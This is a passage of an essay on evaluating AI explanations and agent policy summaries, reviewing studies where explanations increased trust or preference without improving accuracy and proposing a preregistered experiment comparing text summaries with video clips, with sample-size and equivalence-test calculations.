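Suppose someone first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000. She has moved $200,000 of the $400,000 toward the prediction, so the weight is 0.5. The weight did not differ significantly between people with the simple, visible formula and people with the complicated, hidden one. This time, people who saw a formula were no worse at correcting the mistakes.

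Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the flat's odd layout, and that estimating the price first had made them look at it properly. They tested the first idea on another 800 people, some of whom saw a warning in red that the flat had an unusual combination of rooms. Among people who saw no warning, those shown the formula did worse, as before. The difference was no longer significant among people who saw the warning, but the p-value was 0.10 for the stranger of two unusual flats, so the warning may only have reduced the problem.

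These results show a weakness in using action prediction to test policy summaries. Like a good summary, the visible formula showed people how the model worked and helped them predict its output, but it did not help them notice when the output was absurd. Similarly, someone who has read that the short-sighted agent follows the right-hand wall could predict its next turn without realising that it may walk past a key in the middle of the room.

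People's confidence was also a poor guide to how closely they followed a model. In the first experiment, they followed the simple visible model and the complicated hidden one equally closely, but were more confident in the simple one by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The second experiment did not reproduce this difference in confidence.

### More persuasive, but no more useful

An explanation can improve people's decisions just by persuading them to agree with an AI that is better at the task than they are. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found this problem throughout earlier research. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, people with AI advice and explanations 75%, and the AI alone 87%. Participants could have done better by always accepting the AI's advice, even though the explanations appeared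 to help.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In two of the tasks, participants judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative. In the third, they answered 20 logic questions from preparation material for the American law school admission test. The study had 1,626 participants, about 100 in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation.

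For the reviews, most explanations highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. For the logic questions, the researchers adapted or wrote a short argument for each possible answer, so participants read a plausible case for the AI's recommendation even when it was wrong. Some explanations covered only the recommended answer, and others also covered the runner-up. An "adaptive" version included the runner-up only when the AI's confidence was low.

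No explanation improved accuracy significantly over the AI's recommendation and confidence alone. In the beer task, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% with the recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the AI also explained its recommendation. The interval for the effect of that explanation, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 2.5 percentage points worse to half a point better. This is much stronger evidence than the tie in the SySLLM study because each person judged 50 reviews instead of answering three questions, though the groups were about the same size.

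The average combined two opposite effects. In the beer and logic tasks, explaining the recommended answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In the book task, however, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes in that task without help, and the researchers suggest that seeing obvious errors taught them to be careful.

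Participants nevertheless thought some explanations were useful. The table compares the AI's confidence alone with adaptive explanations written by the researchers.

| Task | Rated the AI's help useful, confidence only | Rated it useful, with written or hand-picked explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 57% | 70% |
| Book reviews | 49% | 65% |
| Logic questions | 45% | 63% |

With about 100 people in each group, the beer result alone could be due to chance, but the gap averages 16 points across the three tasks, with an interval from roughly 8 to 23. The table exaggerates the gap a little because these explanations were among the best rated. For the reviews, people rated hand-picked highlights as more useful than the AI's own, by 53% to 38% for beer and 50% to 40% for books, but were no more accurate with them.

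The participants' comments suggest why. In a sample the researchers analysed, 42% mentioned using the explanations, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. Some participants used the highlights to read the reviews faster, which may be a benefit that the accuracy scores did not capture.

These experiments are now old, and the AI was a small language model that answered only 65% of the logic questions correctly. Current models would make far fewer mistakes, so accepting their advice would usually be right. That makes it more important to know whether people would notice the rare mistakes. The explanations have changed too. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) proposes using language models to rewrite technical explanations for each kind of user. People may well prefer such explanations,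 but they also preferred the hand-picked highlights, which did not make their answers more accurate.

### When a different task reverses the preference

The explanation people prefer can depend on what they have to do with it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and two kinds of explanation from a simulated AI: four photographs of meals the AI classed as similar, and a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Of the advice experiments, this one comes closest to comparing showing with telling.

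In the first experiment, 183 people predicted whether the AI would decide that a meal contained more than a certain percentage of fat. The researchers call this a proxy task because it stands in for the decision the AI is supposed to help with. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves; 65 saw the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation, 19 saw recommendations alone, and 18 had no AI.

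| | Predicting the AI's decision | Judging the meal with the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the photographs | 62% | 37% |
| Preferred the ingredients | 38% | 63% |
| Overall accuracy | 64% with either | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, photographs | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, ingredients | 41% | 48% |

People predicting the AI's output preferred the photographs, while people judging the meals preferred the ingredients. But when the AI's advice was wrong, those judging the meals did significantly better with the photographs (p = 0.01). In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and people could see that the meals shown as similar looked nothing like the one they were judging. A list of ingredients could also reveal such mistakes, but people apparently checked it less carefully.

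Buçinca and colleagues think the difference lies in how closely people examined the explanations. People in the first experiment had to study them to predict the AI's decisions, so they preferred the photographs, which they found less demanding. People judging the meals could look at the recommendation and skip the explanation. A small follow-up supports this. When eleven people judged meals while thinking aloud, which made them consider the explanations, eight preferred the photographs.

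Although the samples were small, the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results, which strengthens the evidence for the reversal. Their claim that explanations improved accuracy overall, from 68% to 74%, is weaker because it rests on a comparison with only 19 people. The statistical test also treated every answer as independent, although each person gave 24. Those 19 people also did not see the AI's confidence, which Bansal and colleagues found to be as useful as an explanation.

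The SySLLM participants stated their preference before they had to use either summary. They might have preferred text less, or more, if they had first used both summaries to find a fault in the agent.

### Accepting advice and understanding a policy

The larger studies confirm that people's ratings of explanations don't reliably predict their performance, but don't show that people usually prefer explanations that make them perform worse. The clearest case of people preferring the worse explanation is the meal experiment, where that explanation was worse only when the AI was wrong.

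The robot experiments are the most relevant to policy summaries. Edmonds and colleagues' participants used what they had learned from two attempts to predict a third, which is what a policy summary should help people do. The flat-price experiments are also relevant because a visible formula explains the whole model, not just one prediction. However, a two-term formula is much simpler than most agents' policies, and participants could see the model's answer when they made their decisions.

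Bansal and colleagues studied how people decide whether to accept a single recommendation, and deliberately left out explanations of a whole model. Someone who reads a policy summary before using an agent usually has no recommendation to accept, so we can't infer from this study that policy summaries make people follow bad advice.

But if a plausible argument can persuade people to accept a wrong answer to a logic question, a fluent SySLLM summary might also persuade them that an agent checks for walls when it doesn't. The meal experiment gives some reason to think that people would catch more of these errors if they also saw examples, although photographs of similar meals are only roughly equivalent to clips.

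## How to design a fair comparison

Nobody has yet compared text with clips while keeping everything else the same. A study with a little over a thousand participants could do this. They would see a text summary of the agents, clips of them, both or neither, then try to recognise the agents and predict what they do in new situations.

### The same facts in both media

Education researchers have debated comparisons of media for decades. Kozma recounts Richard Clark's 1983 claim that no medium improves learning by itself, and that any apparent advantage comes from the accompanying method or content. Tversky, Morrison and Betrancourt (2002), in *Animation*, found such differences in studies that seemed to show that animated diagrams teach better than still ones. In a lesson on the heart, for example, only the animation included the blood's pathways.

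To avoid this, researchers should begin with a list of facts. They could record 50 episodes of each agent, write down six facts about its behaviour and check each one by counting how often it holds in the records. They would then describe each fact in a sentence or two of text and show it twice in clips from the same 50 episodes, for about ten seconds each time. If the agent sometimes breaks a habit, both the text and the clips should include this. People who know the agents could then check that the two summaries contain the same facts.

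Some differences would remain. A sentence states a pattern that a viewer has to work out, and a clip shows how an agent moves without a description. Researchers should keep these differences because they are what the study is about. *Media Comparisons*, a 2026 conference paper, similarly asks researchers to hold constant every teaching method that isn't unique to the technology. A text that listed every move in every clip would match the clips better, but nobody would write such a summary for real use.

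A study that matches the content of the text and the demonstrations wouldn't help a developer choose between SySLLM and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, because in practice each method chooses its own content and SySLLM can get facts wrong.

Everyone should have the same study time, say 30 seconds per fact, with the clips repeating and the text staying on screen. People who get both summaries should have no extra time, or any advantage might come from studying longer. Those who get neither can reread the rules of the game.

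Researchers should take the summary away before the questions start. Tversky and colleagues criticise an experiment in which students kept their diagrams during the test, because it measured how well they could read a diagram rather than what they had understood. In practice, people can often look back at a summary, so researchers could return it for a few questions at the end.

### Four groups and two kinds of answer

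Each participant should see only one of the four conditions, since anyone who has read about an agent's habit will look for it in the clips. The group with no summary shows how much people can guess from common sense alone. For example, most people would guess that an agent holding a key will head for the door.

The group with both summaries tests the combination that Admoni and colleagues plan to build. Suppose people score 75% with either text or clips alone. If they also score 75% with both, the second summary adds nothing. If they score 85%, people learn something from each medium that they don't learn from the other.

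This study has a factorial design because it includes all four combinations of text and clips. The main analysis should compare text alone with clips alone. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* describes the usual analysis, which would estimate the effect of text by averaging over people with and without clips. That average would be misleading here because both summaries contain the same facts, so text should help less when people already have the clips.

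The answer format also needs to vary. In the SySLLM identification task, every answer was a video, which may have helped people who had watched clips. In the design proposed here, each participant would learn about two agents, then pick out one from a set of videos and the other from a set of written descriptions. The videos should come from episodes that don't appear in the clips, and the descriptions from a writer who hasn't read the text summaries. Otherwise participants could match a scene or a phrase without understanding it. If readers did better only with written answers and viewers only with videos, that would show an advantage for matching formats, not for either medium.

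The greatest risk of text is that a language model may invent something, and a summary that contains only checked facts removes that risk from the comparison. A final task could test it by having the text group and the combined group study one more agent, whose text includes a false sentence. If the combined group made fewer mistakes based on that sentence, the clips would have worked as a check on the text.

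### Why length matters

*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) shows how an explanation's length can hide the effect of its format. Participants memorised the simple policy that a player called Alice followed to move around a maze, then used decision trees to predict the moves of other agents. A "complete" tree gave an action at every end point, while a "contrastive" tree gave one only where the agent departed from Alice's policy and otherwise indicated that the agent did the same as Alice.

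Contrastive explanations can save space, but the researchers chose policies that produced every combination of small trees (four or five end points) and large trees (nine or ten). Each of the 51 participants answered eight questions, one for each kind of tree in each row of the table.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster answers | Rated easier | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive |
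|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete | 86% | 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete | Complete | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference | 84% | 92% |
| Large | Large | Complete | No significant difference | 90% | 80% |

A researcher who compared only large complete trees with small contrastive ones would have found a tie. When the trees were the same size, people either answered faster with the complete tree or found it easier. The contrastive tree's smaller size had apparently made up for the effort of remembering Alice's policy. No difference in accuracy was significant, but with about 50 answers per cell, the study could have missed large differences.

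Text and clips are harder to match in length, because nobody knows how many words equal a ten-second clip. Researchers can match the number of facts and the study time instead. Each participant should get a short summary of one agent (three facts in 90 seconds) and a long summary of the other (six facts in three minutes). If text did better only when summaries were long, researchers would learn that clips become harder to follow as their number grows.

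### Agents that are hard to tell apart

The study needs agents that nobody can identify from a single word such as "skilled". Suppose four agents all follow the right-hand wall until they find the key, and open the door about equally often. With the key in hand, the first keeps following the wall and the second cuts across the room. The third retraces its steps if it has already passed the door, and otherwise keeps following the wall. The fourth retraces its steps only if it passed the door in the last ten steps, and otherwise keeps following the wall.

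The mixture of simple habits and complicated rules matters because Sumers and colleagues found that language had a larger advantage when rules were more complicated. Testing only agents with complicated rules would favour text, while testing only agents with simple habits would hide any advantage it has. To know the rules exactly, the researchers could program these four agents. They could then train another four as neural networks, whose habits would be less regular. Each participant would learn about one agent from each set.

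For each agent, participants would answer one identification question, choosing among the four agents in the set, and six prediction questions with four options each. The prediction questions should be about rooms that appear in neither summary, at moments when the agents in the set would act differently. Someone who had learned only that the agent tries to reach the door would then do badly. Prediction in new rooms should be the main measure because it is closest to what someone working with an agent needs to do.

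### How many people it takes to find a difference

Suppose that 70% of people answer a question correctly with one medium and 80% with the other. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for the number of people needed in each group:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.842 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With rates of 0.7 and 0.8, the formula becomes

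n = [1.96 × 0.612 + 0.842 × 0.608]² / 0.1² ≈ 293

The study needs about 290 people in each group, three times as many as Admoni and colleagues had. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 75% versus 80%, would take about 1,100 people per group.

### How many it takes to show there is none

A study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the claim rested on a non-significant result.

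An equivalence test can show that any difference between text and clips is too small to matter, although no study can prove that the two are exactly equal. Researchers first choose a margin, such as 10 percentage points. They then run two tests, one to rule out text being at least 10 points worse than clips and the other to rule out text being at least 10 points better. If the data rule out both, the two media are equivalent within that margin. Researchers can reach the same decision by checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −10 and +10. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% risk of error.

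Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare 2 Proportions* gives the formula for percentages of correct answers:

n = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] × [(1.645 + 1.282) / (margin − |p₁ − p₂|)]²

If people are right 75% of the time with either medium and the margin is 10 points, this gives

n = 0.375 × (2.927 / 0.1)² ≈ 321

With about 320 people per group, the study would therefore have an 80% chance of showing equivalence. The table shows how to interpret the results with 322 people per group, assuming scores of around 75% and counting each person as one answer.

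| Gap between text and clips in the results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Less than 4.4 points | Equivalent within 10 points |
| 4.4 to 6.7 points | Undecided |
| More than 6.7 points | One medium is better |

The calculation assumes that the true difference is zero. If text were 3 points better, a study of this size would show equivalence only about 64% of the time. In that case, Zarathu's formula gives a sample size of about 660 people per group, but it overestimates the number needed when the true difference isn't zero. A direct calculation gives about 470.

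Setting the margin requires a judgement about how large a difference matters. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, advise researchers to justify the margin by the consequences of acting on the result. A difference of ten points means one more mistake in every ten answers. A team debugging a game might accept that in exchange for a summary that is quicker to make, but a hospital briefing staff about a robot probably shouldn't. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) recommends reporting the interval beside the margin so that readers can apply a stricter margin.

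### Twelve answers from one person

Each participant would make 12 predictions, so 322 people would give 3,864 answers. These would contain less information than one answer each from 3,864 people. Someone who misread an agent's summary may get all six questions about that agent wrong, and someone who is good at puzzles may get nearly everything right.

If ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person, then m answers from each of n people are worth about

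n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.2, each person's 12 predictions are worth 12 / 3.2 = 3.75 answers, and the whole group's are worth about 1,200. With a correlation of 1, they are worth only 322. Planning for 322 people is therefore safe for a 10-point margin whatever the correlation turns out to be. If it is near 0.2, the study could almost support a margin of 5 points, which takes about 1,285 independent answers. The simplest correct analysis is to work out each person's percentage of correct predictions and compare the averages of the two groups.

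In the SySLLM study by Admoni and colleagues, the correlation between each person's answers could determine whether text and clips count as equivalent. Over all three identification questions, text scored about 2 points below clips. If each person's answers were independent, the 90% interval would run from 8 points in favour of clips to 4 in favour of text, and the two media would be equivalent within a margin of 10 points. With a correlation of 0.5, the interval would extend to 11 points in favour of clips, and they would not be. The researchers also didn't set a margin beforehand, and a margin set after the results are known can be chosen to fit them.

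More participants can't make up for a poor summary, so the researchers should prepare perhaps five texts and five sets of clips for each agent and assign them to participants at random. Even then, studying eight agents in one kind of game gives a narrow basis for conclusions about robots.

### Ratings before scores

Researchers have to decide whether to tell people their scores before asking them to rate a summary. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* reports two small studies, neither of which compared text with clips. In the first, 20 people used two kinds of summary to answer questions about a team of agents. They answered more questions correctly with the new kind, and the researchers told them their accuracy before asking for ratings. Of the seven ratings, only completeness was significantly higher for the new kind (p ≤ 0.04), and that difference wouldn't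 be significant after correcting for seven tests.

A person who has just heard that she got five out of six may rate the summary highly because of her score, so feedback should bring ratings closer to performance. This makes the weak preference in this study more surprising, because people who knew they had done better with one summary still didn't much prefer it. But with 20 people, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

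In the second study, 21 people used written answers to questions such as when two robots would complete a task. The older kind of answer listed only definite conditions, while the new kind also included conditions that might apply. People predicted the robots' behaviour much better with the new answers and rated them higher on all seven scales. The paper doesn't mention telling these participants their scores, yet their ratings followed performance more closely than in the first study. One would expect the opposite if feedback were the main influence. The likelier reason is that the improvement was two to three times as large, relative to the spread in people's scores, and therefore easy to notice.

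The proposed study could separate these explanations. Everyone would rate their summary before learning their score. A random half would then learn how many questions they got right, and everyone would rate the summary again. Finally, participants who had used one medium would see the same agent in the other and say which they would choose for a new agent. Unlike the SySLLM participants, they would be judging the two media after doing the task.

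Researchers should measure confidence after each answer and before any feedback. Participants could state the chance that they were right, from 25% for a pure guess to 100%. If readers' average confidence was 88% and they got 75% of the answers right, they were overconfident by 13 points. Researchers should also compare confidence in right and wrong answers.

### Rules to fix in advance

Before collecting any data, the researchers should preregister the study by publishing a dated plan that they can't quietly change. The plan should state the main measure, the margin, the number of participants, the analysis and the rules for excluding people. This is ordinary practice in psychology. *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification*, for instance, preregistered its equivalence margin and based its sample size on it.

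If researchers want to look at the results halfway through and perhaps stop early, they need to include this in the study plan. *Samples in randomized clinical trials with interim analysis* (Saaibi Meléndez, Botero-Rodríguez and Rincón Rodríguez, 2023) explains that each extra look raises the risk of error, so the study needs more participants to compensate.

Excluding participants can bias a comparison if the summary they saw affects who is excluded, as may have happened in the Ms. Pac-Man experiment with altered screens. Researchers should therefore give everyone the rules quiz and the attention check first, assign only those who pass to a group, and keep everyone they assign.

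Strict exclusion rules also change whom the results describe. Narayanan and colleagues excluded 36 of their 87 participants for failing the practice questions twice, and say that their findings may hold only for people comfortable with such tasks. They also dropped answers that took more than two minutes, but found the same results when they included those answers. Any study with a time limit should run the same check.

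The three groups with summaries need 322 people each. The group without one can be smaller, because 100 people are enough to detect an improvement of about 16 points. The total is 1,066. If 10% fail the opening checks, the researchers must recruit about 1,185 people. If the failure rate matches that in Narayanan and colleagues' study, they must recruit about 1,820. At the £3.75 that Admoni and colleagues paid each participant, recruiting 1,185 people would cost about £4,400 before bonuses and fees.

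### Which result would favour which view

If readers predicted the agents' actions better than viewers did, whether the answers were written or filmed, that would be good evidence for text. If the advantage appeared only for agents with conditional rules, it would support the narrower claim that text is better for policies that are hard to see in a few examples.

Demonstrations would be favoured if people who watched clips made better predictions than people who read text. They would also be favoured if adding clips to text clearly helped, particularly if the clips kept people from being misled by the false sentence. In the second case, the best summary would probably contain both, even if text alone did as well as clips alone.

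Whichever medium does better, the case for judging explanations by performance would be stronger if people strongly preferred one medium but predicted no better with it, or if they became more confident but no more accurate. If ratings and scores agreed throughout, researchers could reasonably rely more on questionnaires, which are much cheaper than tests. If ratings matched scores only among people who had been told how they did, researchers could still use ratings, but would have to test people first.

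If people understood an agent equally well from text and demonstrations but most preferred text, developers would have a sensible reason to provide text. People would get the summary they like and lose little or no understanding. But this would hold only if both groups had clearly scored higher than people given no summary, because the two media would also pass an equivalence test if people learned nothing from either.
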